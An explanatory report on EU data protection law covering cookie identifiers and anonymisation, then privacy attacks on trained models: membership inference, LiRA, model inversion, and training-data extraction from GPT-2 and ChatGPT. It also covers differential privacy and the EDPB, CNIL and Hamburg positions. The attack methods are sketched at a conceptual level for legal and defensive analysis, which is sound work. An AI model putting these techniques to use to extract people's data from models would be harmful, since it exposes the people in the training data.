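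Companies that target adverts by tracking people's behaviour online process personal data even if they attach no names to it, according to regulators and to Zuiderveen Borgesius (2016) in *Singling out people without knowing their names*. Many of these companies have argued the opposite. A name is only one of the identifiers that a company can attach to data about someone, and a cookie is more practical for reaching a particular browser than a name that hundreds of people may share. Zuiderveen Borgesius also argued that many of the privacy risks remain without a name, and that treating such data as personal fits the law's aim of protecting fairness and privacy.

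Purtova observes in *From knowing by name to targeting* (2022) that lawyers have paid relatively little attention to what identification is. The article distinguishes several types. Look-up identification finds a person's entry in a register, such as an internet provider's customer list. Recognition establishes that someone is the same person as before. Session identification follows someone through a single visit, and classification places them in a category. Purtova adds targeting to these types.

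The firm cannot look a91 up, but it recognises the browser and classifies its user as a reader of sports pages. An earlier version of the article, *From knowing by name to personalisation* (2021), proposes a contextual reading of *Breyer* that would bring every type within the GDPR. There is a good case for this reading. The German websites kept their logs partly to help prosecute attackers, which requires a name, whereas an advertiser can work without one.

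On the opposing view, someone is identifiable only if there is a route to their civil identity, meaning a name or another official record of who they are. Supporters of this view can cite the statement in *Breyer* that a dynamic IP address does not reveal anyone's identity, and *EDPS v SRB*, where the CJEU described pseudonymisation as reducing the risk that someone will connect a dataset with "the identity of data subjects". They can also argue that pseudonymised data normally carry one code per person. If a unique code were enough to identify someone, such data would be personal for everyone who held them, but the Court has ruled that they are not necessarily personal for every holder.

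*Identity, Profiles and Pseudonyms in the Digital Environment* treats a profile, but not a pseudonym, as capable of identifying someone by itself, because a profile exposes the person to scrutiny. On this view, the pseudonym "a91" would identify nobody, but the reading history attached to it might.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) suggest an answer to the argument about codes. They define identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. A medical researcher may hold a table in which row 17 has a unique code, but the researcher can't use that code to treat patient 17 differently. The advertising firm, however, can use a91 to treat a person differently whenever their browser presents its cookie.

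This seems the better reading because it is consistent with all three judgments and explains why Article 4(1) lists online identifiers alongside names. Other authors support parts of it. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the guidelines, accepts that a unique record does not by itself identify anyone. Erdos (2022), in *Identification in personal data*, argues against interpreting the GDPR's exceptions for people whom a controller cannot identify too broadly, and would not apply them to information used to target a specific individual.

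However, the Court has not adopted the EDPB's definition, and companies may well contest it. At an EDPB event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation, participants disagreed about whether online identifiers are personal data and whether regulators should reconsider the concept of singling out (EDPB, 2026). Of the 115 participants, 61 came from companies and business associations.

### Cookie a91 in different hands

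Whether the person labelled a91 is identifiable depends on who holds the cookie label and what other information they have. Three kinds of company besides the advertising firm might receive the label: the news site that shows the page, the ad exchange that auctions the advertising space on it, and the shoe company that pays for the advert.

| Holder | Information it has | Route to a name | Can it treat a91 differently? |
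|---|---|---|---|
| News site | Label, IP address, pages read, subscriber accounts | Through the account, or possibly the IP address | Yes |
| Ad exchange | Label, IP address, page on screen | Possibly through the IP address or a bidder | Yes |
| Shoe company with monthly totals | 40,000 showings and 1,200 clicks | None | No |
| Shoe company with labels and orders | Label, name, delivery address | Through the order | Yes |

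If a91 logs in to a subscription, the news site can connect the label to a name, so the label is personal data under any interpretation. If a91 has no account, the site still has the IP address. Under *Breyer*, that address is personal data if the site has legal means of getting the name from the internet provider. The label stored beside it should then be personal data too, as the TC String was in *IAB Europe*.

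The exchange has no subscribers, but it has the IP address and passes the label to companies that want to bid. If one of them is a shop that knows a91 as a customer, the label is personal data for that transfer under *EDPS v SRB*, and indirectly for the exchange as well. A contract forbidding bidders to identify anyone would help the exchange only a little. The EDPB's draft guidelines do not treat a contractual ban like a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore a contract.

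If the shoe company receives only the monthly totals, it cannot use them to distinguish a91 from anyone else, so they are not a91's personal data. If it also receives the label and a91 buys a pair of shoes, it can match the label with a name and a delivery address.

The academic dispute therefore matters in only some of these cases. It would matter if the exchange deleted the IP address on arrival, kept the label and shared it with nobody who knew a91's name. On the civil-identity view, the exchange would then hold no personal data, even if it used the label to choose a91's adverts for a year.

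The EDPB considers a very similar case. Several websites send an advertising company only the pages each user visited and a pseudonym derived from the characteristics of the user's device, without names, IP addresses or email addresses. The company uses the pseudonyms to follow people across sites, profile them and choose their adverts. The EDPB concludes that these people are identifiable to the company because it can and does distinguish them and treat them differently.

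### The EDPB's test for anonymous data

The EDPB adopted the draft guidelines on 7 July 2026. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The guidelines update the Working Party's 2014 opinion on anonymisation, which also had three criteria. The new criteria are No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meet all three are anonymous, while data that fail one need further analysis and may still be anonymous.

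Data meet the first criterion, No Record Isolation, if they contain no combination of attributes unique to one person. A person's record includes every line known to concern them, so the result can depend on how a company stores its data. Each line in the click log holds three yes-or-no facts: sports pages, evening and click. Without cookie labels, only eight different lines are possible. The log covers ten million ad views, so it is unlikely that any line is unique.

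The labels let the firm group all the lines about a91. If a91 saw the advert twenty times, there are 8²⁰ possible sequences of lines, more than a billion billion. Some are much more likely than others, but a91's sequence may well be unique. Replacing "a91" with a random code would not change that, since the same code would still link the lines.

The "No Linkage" test concerns whether someone can connect a record with another about the same person in a different dataset. If the log also gave the exact time of each showing, the news site could probably match the log's lines to visits in its own records. The EDPB thinks answers to an opinion survey might pass, provided they include no demographic details that would lead back to the respondents.

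No Inference is the most complicated of the criteria. The test is whether someone can use the data to draw a conclusion that is "specific" and "meaningful". A conclusion is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it is liable to affect that person's rights and interests, and if it depends on the data under examination and could not come from general knowledge or data about the general population.

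Totals can fail this criterion. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that it pays its engineers a total of €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them form a team costing €480,000. Anyone with both documents can calculate that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. If only a few employees can open the report and its contents are not available elsewhere, the published total fails the criterion only for those employees.

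A general pattern can support a conclusion about someone without itself being their personal data. For example, someone might infer from "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green. Only the conclusion is his personal data. Similarly, a bank may find in anonymised loan records that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and conclude that a new applicant is a high risk. Because the applicant was never in the records, the conclusion is not meaningful in the EDPB's sense, and the records could still be anonymous.

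When it is unclear what a conclusion about a person depends on, the EDPB suggests comparing the supposedly anonymous result with the one the same process would produce if that person's records were removed from the original dataset. If the conclusion can be drawn equally well from both results, it comes from what the rest of the data show about people in general, not from that person's records. If it can be drawn only from the first, that result depends on the person's records and relates to them.

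The word "meaningful" may mislead here, since a loan refusal matters a great deal to the applicant. The EDPB is testing whether the bank's records are anonymous, and its example does not imply that the bank's conclusion about the applicant is anonymous too.

A company can apply the three criteria in a simplified or a contextual way. Under the simplified approach, it ignores differences in what various people know and can do, so it may treat some anonymous data as personal. Under the contextual approach, which follows *EDPS v SRB*, it considers each relevant holder separately. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would bother to identify anyone, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. It also expects AI agents to make identification cheaper and faster, so data that are anonymous today may not stay anonymous.

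### The proposal to change the definition

On 19 November 2025, two months after *EDPS v SRB*, the European Commission proposed to amend the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person with the means it was reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person.

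The first part resembles *EDPS v SRB*. The second part conflicts with what the Court held about passing data on. The ad exchange could no longer be treated as handling personal data merely because one of its bidders might know a91's name, although that bidder would still be handling personal data.

The proposal would also have let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal data for certain organisations. The Commission would have done this through an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that it adopts under an existing law without a full legislative process.

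In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a statement of 11 February on their joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS urged legislators to reject the new definition, though they supported several other parts of the package. They argued that the definition went beyond the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also opposed the implementing act, because deciding what is no longer personal data means deciding where data protection law applies. EDRi feared that companies could escape the law simply by claiming they could not identify anyone.

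How much the change would help advertising companies depends on the meaning of "identify", which the Commission did not propose to define. If singling someone out is enough, the exchange identifies a91 by its own means, and the label remains personal data for the exchange. If identification requires a name, the exchange would be much more likely to fall outside the GDPR.

The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states' governments had agreed their position on the package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their text, document ST 14756/26, keeps the present definition of personal data. The European Parliament and the Council must approve the same text before any amendment becomes law, and until then Article 4(1) applies unchanged.

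## What can a trained model reveal about the people it was trained on?

The click model's three parameters, −4, 1.5 and 0.5, summarise ten million ad views, and nobody could work out from them whether a91 ever clicked on an advert. Most models have far more parameters, and some contain people's records outright. If someone with access to a model can recover facts about a person in its training data, deleting that data doesn't fully protect that person. Regulators consider this risk when they decide whether a model is itself personal data.

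### How different models hold training data

*Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem for secure facilities where researchers analyse health records. Staff check every table and graph before it leaves the facility, but a trained model is usually too complex to check by eye. Besides the parameters, the model file may contain variable names, the settings of the training software and, for some kinds of model, part of the training data. The team interviewed 14 British and 6 foreign facilities and found no mature procedures for checking models.

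A regression like the click model typically has one parameter for each input, so it can store little information about individual records. It can still expose someone with an unusual characteristic. If the advertising firm added a parameter for each town, and only one visitor in the log came from a particular town, that town's parameter would depend almost entirely on whether the visitor had clicked.

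A k-nearest-neighbours model stores its training records and uses them for every prediction. If a bank sets k to 5, the software finds the five past borrowers most similar to a new applicant. If four of them repaid, it predicts an 80% chance of repayment. The bank cannot delete the borrowers' records without destroying the model.

A support vector machine stores only some of its training records. It draws a boundary between two groups, such as good and bad payers, and the training examples that fix the boundary's position are called support vectors. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) point out in *Algorithms that remember* that these examples are stored in the model. Jefferson and colleagues worry that a well-meaning researcher could take such a model out of a secure facility without realising that the file contains patients' data.

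Many recommender systems learn a short list of numbers, called a vector, for each user and each product. To predict a user's interest in a product, the system multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If user 4417 has the vector (0.9, −0.2) and a pair of running shoes has (2, 1), the score is 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.6. The entries have no obvious meaning, but the system learned user 4417's vector from what that user viewed and bought. It stores each user's vector under their ID, so this part of the model is effectively a table with one row for each user in the training data.

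Recommendations based on other customers' behaviour can also reveal a person's purchases to people who never see the purchase records. Veale and colleagues cite an early demonstration of this. For instance, someone who knows several of a customer's purchases could watch the "customers also bought" lists for those products. If the same new item appears on all of them around the same time, the customer has probably bought it.

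Large neural networks have no such rows, and nobody can point to the parameters that hold a particular record. The networks can still reproduce some of their training data. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word. Even the lower figure would be a gigabyte for a model trained on a terabyte of text. Larger models memorise more, and models are more likely to memorise passages that occur often in the training data. Research suggests that models need some memorisation to perform well on new data, so developers cannot simply treat it as a fault to remove.

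### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Researchers have developed several methods for finding out what a model reveals, and they call these methods attacks even when they are testing their own models. The simplest is membership inference, in which the attacker already has someone's record and tries to find out whether the developer used it to train the model. That one fact may be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone whose record is in the training data has that disease.

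The attack works because models often make more confident predictions about their training records than about new ones. The difference tends to be largest when a model overfits, meaning it has learned the peculiarities of its training records and performs much worse on others.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tested such attacks on cloud services from Google and Amazon that built models from customers' data. The researchers could send records to the finished models and see the predictions, but could not inspect the models. One dataset contained 197,324 shoppers' records, each listing which of 600 products the person had bought. The researchers gave each service 10,000 of these records and had it build a model that sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles.

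They then trained 20 "shadow models" on records that the target models had not used. Because they knew which records had gone into each shadow model, they could compare its predictions for those records with its predictions for others. They used these comparisons to train an attack model that recognised the pattern of confidence typical of training records. Finally, they applied the attack model to the predictions of the Google and Amazon models.

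The test used equal numbers of training records and other records, so random guessing would have been right half the time. In the table below, precision is the share of records labelled as training data that really were training data. The figures are medians across the 100 purchasing styles.

| Target model | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
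| Google | 99.9% | 65.6% | 94% |
| Amazon, default settings | 94.1% | 46.8% | 74% |
| Amazon, up to 100 passes over the data | 100% | 50.4% | 84% |

All three models overfitted badly. But the attack worked best on Google's model, which had the smallest gap between its two accuracy figures, so overfitting cannot be the whole explanation. Precision was still about 90% when the attackers trained their shadow models on artificial records instead of real shopping data. They produced these records by repeatedly querying the Google model. They also attacked a Google model trained on 10,000 hospital stays in Texas, and precision was above 70% for half of the medical procedures the model predicted.

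### Why average accuracy is misleading

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that average accuracy is a poor measure of how dangerous these attacks are. They imagined an attack that identifies 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. It completely exposes those few users, but its average accuracy is only 0.001 × 100% + 0.999 × 50%, or 50.05%. An attack that is right 50.05% of the time for every user has the same average accuracy but is practically useless.

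Researchers have recommended measuring how many training records an attack finds when it is allowed very few false positives, which are records it wrongly labels as training data. Suppose a hospital trained a model on the records of 1,000 of a city's million residents. An attack that is right 60% of the time, for patients and non-patients alike, would flag 600 of the patients and 399,600 other people. A flagged person would have only a 0.15% chance of being a patient.

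Suppose another attack finds just 5% of the patients but wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of the other residents. Its list would contain 50 patients and about ten other people, so anyone on it would very probably be a patient. Yet on a test with equal numbers of patients and non-patients, the attack's average accuracy would be only 52.5%.

Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in a real attack, which labelled a record as training data if the model's loss on it was low enough. Loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct answer. They tested the attack on a model that classified small photographs, using 25,000 training images and 25,000 others. The attack was right 60% of the time on average, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it was most confident. When the researchers allowed false positives for only 0.1% of the images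 outside the training set, the attack found no training images.

One reason is that some images are easy to classify. A model can have a very low loss on a clear picture of a ship that it has never processed before, whereas a low loss on a strange or blurred picture is much more suspicious. The team's own method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack or LiRA, allows for this by judging each record against its own history. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the record and some without it, and notes how the loss varies in each group. The attacker then compares the target model's loss with both groups:

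Λ = p(loss | trained with the record) / p(loss | trained without the record)

A ratio of 4 means that the observed loss is four times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. The attacker can require a very high ratio before concluding that a record was in the training data, which keeps false positives rare. At low false-positive rates, LiRA was about ten times as powerful as earlier attacks.

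*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA is still widely regarded as the best attack of its kind at very low false-positive rates. The paper also found that LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio of a model's loss on new records to its loss on training records. A developer can calculate that ratio with little computation, without training any shadow models. According to the paper, attackers who can see only a model's outputs do nearly as well as those who have its parameters, so keeping the parameters secret offers little protection against membership inference.

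*RecPS* (2025) applies the method beyond classifiers, to score privacy risks in recommender systems. It uses the "offline" version of LiRA, which needs only shadow models trained without the record. This version takes less computation but is slightly less accurate.

### Can membership inference prove that a company used a record?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that it would be statistically unsound for a person to use membership inference as evidence that a company trained a large commercial model on their data. Convincing evidence requires a low false-positive rate, and measuring that rate requires knowing how the model would have behaved if the company had left out that person's record. Researchers can find this out in a laboratory by retraining the model without the record, but an outsider does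 not know what else was in a commercial model's training data and could not afford to retrain it anyway.

Some researchers have tried to estimate the false-positive rate by testing the attack on texts written after the company collected its training data. The model can't have been trained on those texts, but they also differ from older ones in content. An article about a storm in 2023, for example, contains names and dates that earlier articles don't. An attack may therefore seem to detect training data when it is only separating old texts from new ones.

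Another idea is to compare a published article with an unpublished draft. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing an article can influence other texts. If websites quote it and the company trains on them, the model may favour the published version even if the company never used the article itself.

Someone who prepares in advance can get around this argument. Before publishing an article, a news organisation could add a random nine-digit number to it, chosen from a billion possibilities. It could later compare the model's loss on that number with its loss on all the others. If the model was not trained on the article and nothing else revealed the number, the real number is no more likely than any other to have a low loss, so the chance that it is among the k numbers with the lowest loss is at most k in a billion. For the lowest ten, that is one in a hundred million.

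Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks that owners add to their data before release, and the recovery of long passages from the model, as proof. None of these kinds of proof is much help to a customer whose bank trained a model on an ordinary repayment record, because the customer could not plant a random number in it. The bank can run a sound test that the customer cannot, because it has the training data and can retrain the model without the record. The argument of Zhang and colleagues is therefore about the limits of what outsiders can prove, and it does not show that models are safe.

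### Reconstructing characteristics and faces

In model inversion, an attacker uses a model to estimate unknown characteristics of a person. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term in a study of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug whose correct dose depends partly on a patient's genes. The researchers could predict a patient's genetic markers from a dosing model and some demographic information about the patient.

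The method uses the model to infer a missing input. Suppose the attacker knows a patient's age, weight, medical history and dose, but not which of three variants of a gene the patient has. The attacker enters each variant in turn and compares the predicted dose with the real one. After adjusting for how common each variant is, the attacker picks the best match.

It is debatable whether this reveals anything about the training subjects in particular. If a gene affects the right dose of warfarin, it also does so in patients outside the training data, and the same calculation works for them. Shokri and colleagues objected to using model inversion as a measure of privacy for this reason. They thought the creator of an accurate model could not prevent such inferences, because the relationship holds for the whole population.

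A later study, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015), directly compared people inside and outside the training data. It used a survey that asked Americans how they liked their steak cooked, whether they smoked and whether they had ever cheated on a partner. A website for sharing models offered a decision tree trained on the answers. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, and this one also listed how many respondents had followed each path.

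The attackers assumed they knew a respondent's other answers and tried to infer the one about cheating. With the tree and its counts, they identified 21.1% of the 332 usable respondents who had admitted to cheating, without wrongly accusing anyone. On a larger survey of 16,127 people, they tried to infer who had watched a pornographic film in the past year. Again they made no false accusations, but they found only 0.7% of those who had said yes.

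To test whether being in the training data mattered, the researchers trained new trees on random halves of each survey. The attack was much less precise for the people left out, so the model revealed something about its training subjects beyond what it implied about everyone else. The same was true of an attack that did not use the counts, but the counts made the accusations of cheating more reliable. Without them, about one in seven accusations was wrong. If a path holds only one or two people, its count comes close to describing those individuals.

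The same study reconstructed faces. The researchers trained facial recognition models on seven photographs of each of 40 people. Given a photograph, a model returned a confidence score for each of the 40 names. The attacker had a name and the model, but no photographs. The attacker's software started with a blank image and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the model's confidence score for that name.

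The result was a blurry but often recognisable face. The researchers asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest of the three models, the workers were right more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled almost 95% of the time. The workers did worse with the other two models, but still much better than chance.

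This attack worked so well partly because each of the model's categories was a single person. Inverting a model that sorts photographs into "cat" and "dog" would produce an image of a typical cat, which is not anyone's personal data. Even for faces, inversion produces a likeness of the category, not a training photograph. Later attacks have produced sharper faces by using image generators trained on public photographs, but some of the detail comes from the generator, so a sharp image is not necessarily accurate. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart also found that rounding the confidence scores was a simple partial defence. It made their attack much less effective, although they did not test whether an attacker could adapt to it.

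### Extracting training data from language models

Training-data extraction recovers actual records, even if the attacker does not know in advance what they contain. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. The researchers chose GPT-2 because the model and the web pages were public, so the experiment would not expose any secrets.

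They had the model generate 200,000 texts by each of three methods. The most productive method started each text with a few words from a random web page. They then had to find the memorised texts among the 600,000. A high probability under GPT-2 was not enough, since the model also gave high probabilities to trivial passages such as "I love you" repeated many times. So they looked for texts that were likely under GPT-2 but not by another measure. One such measure was how much an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the text. It can shrink a repetitive passage to almost nothing, but not a list of names and telephone numbers. If GPT-2 gives such a list a high probability, it has probably memorised it.

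The team ranked the texts by six measures and selected 100 for each combination of method and measure, or 1,800 in total. They searched for these texts on the web, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. They found 604 distinct memorised examples. Of these, 46 named individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for businesses and half for private individuals. One text gave a person's full name, postal and email addresses, and telephone and fax numbers.

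The success rate of 33.5% applies only to the texts the researchers checked, which they had chosen as the most suspicious. It does not mean that GPT-2 had memorised a third of its training data, or that a third of its output was copied. However, the researchers checked only a small sample, and a determined attacker could generate many more texts.

GPT-2 could reproduce some passages that appeared in only one training document, even though it did not noticeably overfit. Its average loss on the training data was only about 10% lower than on new text, which many developers at the time would have taken as a sign that it had memorised little. The ratio of losses in the 2026 study of LiRA is useful for monitoring a model as a whole, but because it is an average, it can miss the few people whose details the model has memorised.

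A model can also cause harm by repeating public data. The person whose details GPT-2 reproduced had posted them online as contact information for a software project. Carlini and colleagues argued that a chatbot might give such details to someone who had asked about something else. This could happen without an attack, because the texts they found were ordinary model output.

In 2018, Veale and colleagues knew of no documented attacks on models outside research and said it was unclear how well such attacks would work in practice. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) found that an attack based on repeated words made ChatGPT, a widely used commercial product, output memorised training data. The researchers then analysed how much of it contained personal information. They also collected output from 17 other models.

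Extraction is usually stronger evidence than membership inference, because a long, exact match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Short answers are harder to interpret. If a chatbot gives someone's work email address correctly, it may have memorised the address or worked it out from the person's name and the employer's usual format. A correct telephone number is much harder to guess.

### Differential privacy

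Failed attacks can't prove that a model is safe, since someone may later invent a better one. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much more any attack, including a future one, can reveal because one person's data was included. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, by Dwork and Roth, is the standard textbook.

The guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, which are identical except that one also contains the data of one additional person. M is the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result, such as a statistic or a trained model. The procedure must include some randomness, so that the same data can lead to different results. It satisfies differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

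Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The inequality must hold whichever of the two datasets includes the additional person. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give a stronger guarantee. If ε is 0.1, including one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105.

For example, a study might publish the number of smokers among its participants. Adding one person changes the true count by at most one. The researchers can achieve an ε of 0.1 by adding random noise from a suitable distribution, which shifts the count by ten on average. If 3,000 participants smoke, they might publish 2,991. Readers learn almost nothing from that figure about whether a particular participant smokes, but it is still accurate enough for medical research. Developers of neural networks can similarly limit how far one person's data can shift the parameters during training and add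 noise to each update.

The guarantee also limits membership inference. An attack's true-positive rate is the probability that it flags a person whose data are in the training set, and its false-positive rate is the probability that it flags a person whose data are not. With an ε of 0.1, the true-positive rate is at most 1.105 times the false-positive rate. An attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of people outside the training set could therefore correctly flag at most about 0.11% of those in it.

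A company can claim differential privacy while promising very little. If ε is 8, e^8 is about 2,981, and the inequality no longer rules out an attack that finds 99.9% of training subjects at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The strength of the guarantee also depends on whether it protects a person or a single line of data. The advertising firm's log might contain 20 lines about a91. If the firm protected each line with an ε of 0.1, the combined ε for a91 would be 2, and the factor e^ε would rise from 1.105 to about 7.4.

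Differentially private training offers strong protection, but Carlini and colleagues noted that it often makes models less accurate, especially on rare kinds of data, and takes longer. The leading language models of 2020, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, did not use it.

### The smoker who was not in the study

Even perfect protection for the people in the training data would not protect everyone a model affects. Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding raises her premiums whether or not the study includes her data. It may also help her by persuading her to join a programme to stop smoking.

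Suppose the study satisfies differential privacy with an ε of 0.1, and that without Mary's data it would have a 90% chance of concluding that smoking causes cancer. If we apply the inequality to both possible outcomes, the chance with her data must lie between 88.9% and 91.0%. Her decision to take part therefore hardly changes what the insurer learns. The insurer needs only the published finding and the fact that Mary smokes, which she may have stated on her application.

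Shokri and colleagues point out that no useful model can offer the stronger guarantee of revealing nothing new about the people it is applied to. If the insurer could learn nothing about new customers' risks from a model, the model would be useless to it.

The EDPB's test for anonymous data similarly compares results with and without one person's records. Mary would pay a higher premium either way, and a bank would still refuse to lend to an applicant who has never had a loan. If the bank trained its credit model with an ε of 0.1, the model would reveal almost nothing about whether any one borrower's record was used, but it would still give that applicant a low score.

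## When do regulators treat a trained model as personal data?

Until the end of 2024, Europe's data protection regulators had no common position on whether a trained model can itself be personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's authority concluded that language models do not store personal data. In September, the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data in Article 4(1) of the GDPR. The EDPB answered in Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December, that such a model is not always anonymous and that regulators must examine each case. The opinion guides national authorities but does not bind the courts.

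### The EDPB's test

The opinion covers only models trained on personal data. Developers design some of these models to provide information about the people in the training data. For example, a speech model may be trained on recordings of one person's voice to imitate it, or a model may be meant to answer questions about particular people with facts from its training data. The EDPB considers that such models necessarily contain personal data, so they can never be anonymous.

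Most developers do not intend their models to provide information about the people in the training data. According to the EDPB, that information may still remain "absorbed" in the parameters, in a mathematical form that looks nothing like the original records. This change of form does not stop the model from being personal data if someone can extract the information.

The EDPB accepts that a model of this sort is anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that somebody could extract a training subject's personal data directly from the model, for instance by analysing its parameters, and an "insignificant" likelihood that somebody could obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. The EDPB takes this threshold from *Breyer* and *OC v Commission*. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or others, including people who were never supposed to have the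 model, are reasonably likely to use.

The likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model must be insignificant for every person in the training data. A language model that readily outputs one person's telephone number fails this test, even if the likelihood is insignificant for ten million others. It also fails if the number tends to appear by accident, because the EDPB does not require a deliberate attack.

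Authorities should first apply the regulators' current criteria for anonymous data, which in 2024 were the three that the Working Party set out in 2014. If data do not meet all the criteria, a thorough evaluation follows, and the EDPB expects most models to need one.

The EDPB did not estimate how many models would pass its test for anonymity, but some readers have drawn stronger conclusions from its opinion. Nolte and colleagues take it to imply that most models trained on personal data are themselves personal data. The French regulator's announcement, CNIL's *AI* (2025), describes the opinion as a reminder that the GDPR "often" applies to such models.

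### The evidence developers must provide

Regulators can seldom tell from a model's parameters whether it contains somebody's data, so they depend heavily on the developer's evidence. The EDPB suggests that they examine how the developer chose its sources, whether it removed unnecessary personal data, and whether it used methods that reduce overfitting or provide differential privacy. They should also check the results of attacks on the model, but these results are evidence only about the attacks the developer tried.

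The amount of testing depends on who can use the model. A published model is exposed to an unknown number of people with unknown methods, while an internal model may be available only to a few employees. Developers cannot rely on a filter that removes names from a chatbot's answers, because the assessment must also cover direct access to the model, where the filter may not apply.

If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it may find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR. Developers have this duty even if they aim to produce an anonymous model, because training on personal data is processing. A developer that has done no tests will therefore find it hard to claim anonymity.

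The CNIL has turned the opinion into a procedure. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists signs that a model may have memorised personal data, including names or exact dates of birth in the training data, rare or duplicated records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and an ability to generate content similar to the training data. A single sign is sometimes enough to require attack tests. The absence of all of them does not prove that a model is safe.

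In one of the CNIL's examples, a model predicts the risk of lung cancer from air pollution, using patients' locations, medical histories and habits. Few patients come from certain areas, so their records are unusual. An attacker might use the model's scores to find out whether one of these patients has cancer. The CNIL considers these rare records enough reason to test the model.

In another example, a hospital trains a language model on public text and then on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries to the model extract personal data that was in the public text. The hospital therefore knows that the GDPR applies, but not whether patients' data are equally exposed. It can assume that they are and protect the model accordingly, or try stronger attacks to find out.

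The CNIL also accepts that a system may reveal nothing about the people in its training data even if the model inside it is not anonymous. Using such a system may fall outside the GDPR if users cannot access the model itself and filters and other safeguards make extraction of personal data very unlikely. The provider must always test this by attacking the system. This approach fits *EDPS v SRB*, since a customer who can only send queries is in a different position from the company that has the parameters.

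A finding that a model is anonymous may not last. If a new attack later extracts personal data from the model, the provider may have to report a data breach to the CNIL within 72 hours. The provider is not necessarily at fault if its original analysis was sound and nobody could have foreseen the attack, but the CNIL may still require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

### Hamburg's argument about language models

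*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues the opposite, that the language model inside a chatbot contains no personal data. In the authority's view, people therefore have no right to see, correct or erase anything in the model itself, although the GDPR does apply to training and to the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

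The argument starts from how these models process text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. After "Mü", the model's parameters make "ller" more likely in some contexts than "he", which would form "Mühe" ("effort"), but the model does not store the name.

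HmbBfDI then compared tokens with information that the CJEU has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, examination answers and the TC String. Each of these points to a particular person or describes something about them. A token such as "ller" does neither, and the authority thought the same of the mathematical relationships between tokens. In its view, the contents of a language model therefore do not "relate to" anyone, so it does not matter whether somebody has the means to identify a person.

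This argument is convincing for most of what a language model learns, such as that "ller" often follows "Mü" in German, but much less so for memorised passages. If a model reliably completes someone's name with their address and telephone number, the parameters together hold information about that person, even though no single parameter does. The authority wrote that personal data need a "direct, targeted association" with an individual, but *Nowak* requires only a link through content, purpose or effect.

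The paper also questioned whether extraction proves that a model stores personal data. A plausible output may match the training data by coincidence, and researchers need the original data to check. The authority thought that attacks might not count as means of identification under *Breyer*, because they might take disproportionate effort, or might be illegal in Germany if they overcame a developer's safeguards.

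Those points about difficult attacks are reasonable, but they do not cover every case. The authority associated memorisation with models fine-tuned for specific tasks, but Carlini and colleagues had already extracted contact details from GPT-2, a general model, and found memorised text in its ordinary output. Someone who obtains a telephone number this way can check it without the training data by dialling it.

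The authority also set membership inference aside because it shows what data a developer probably used, not what the model stores. The EDPB, however, includes membership inference among the attacks that developers should test. Under the EDPB's approach, a model might not be anonymous even if nobody can recover a complete record from it.

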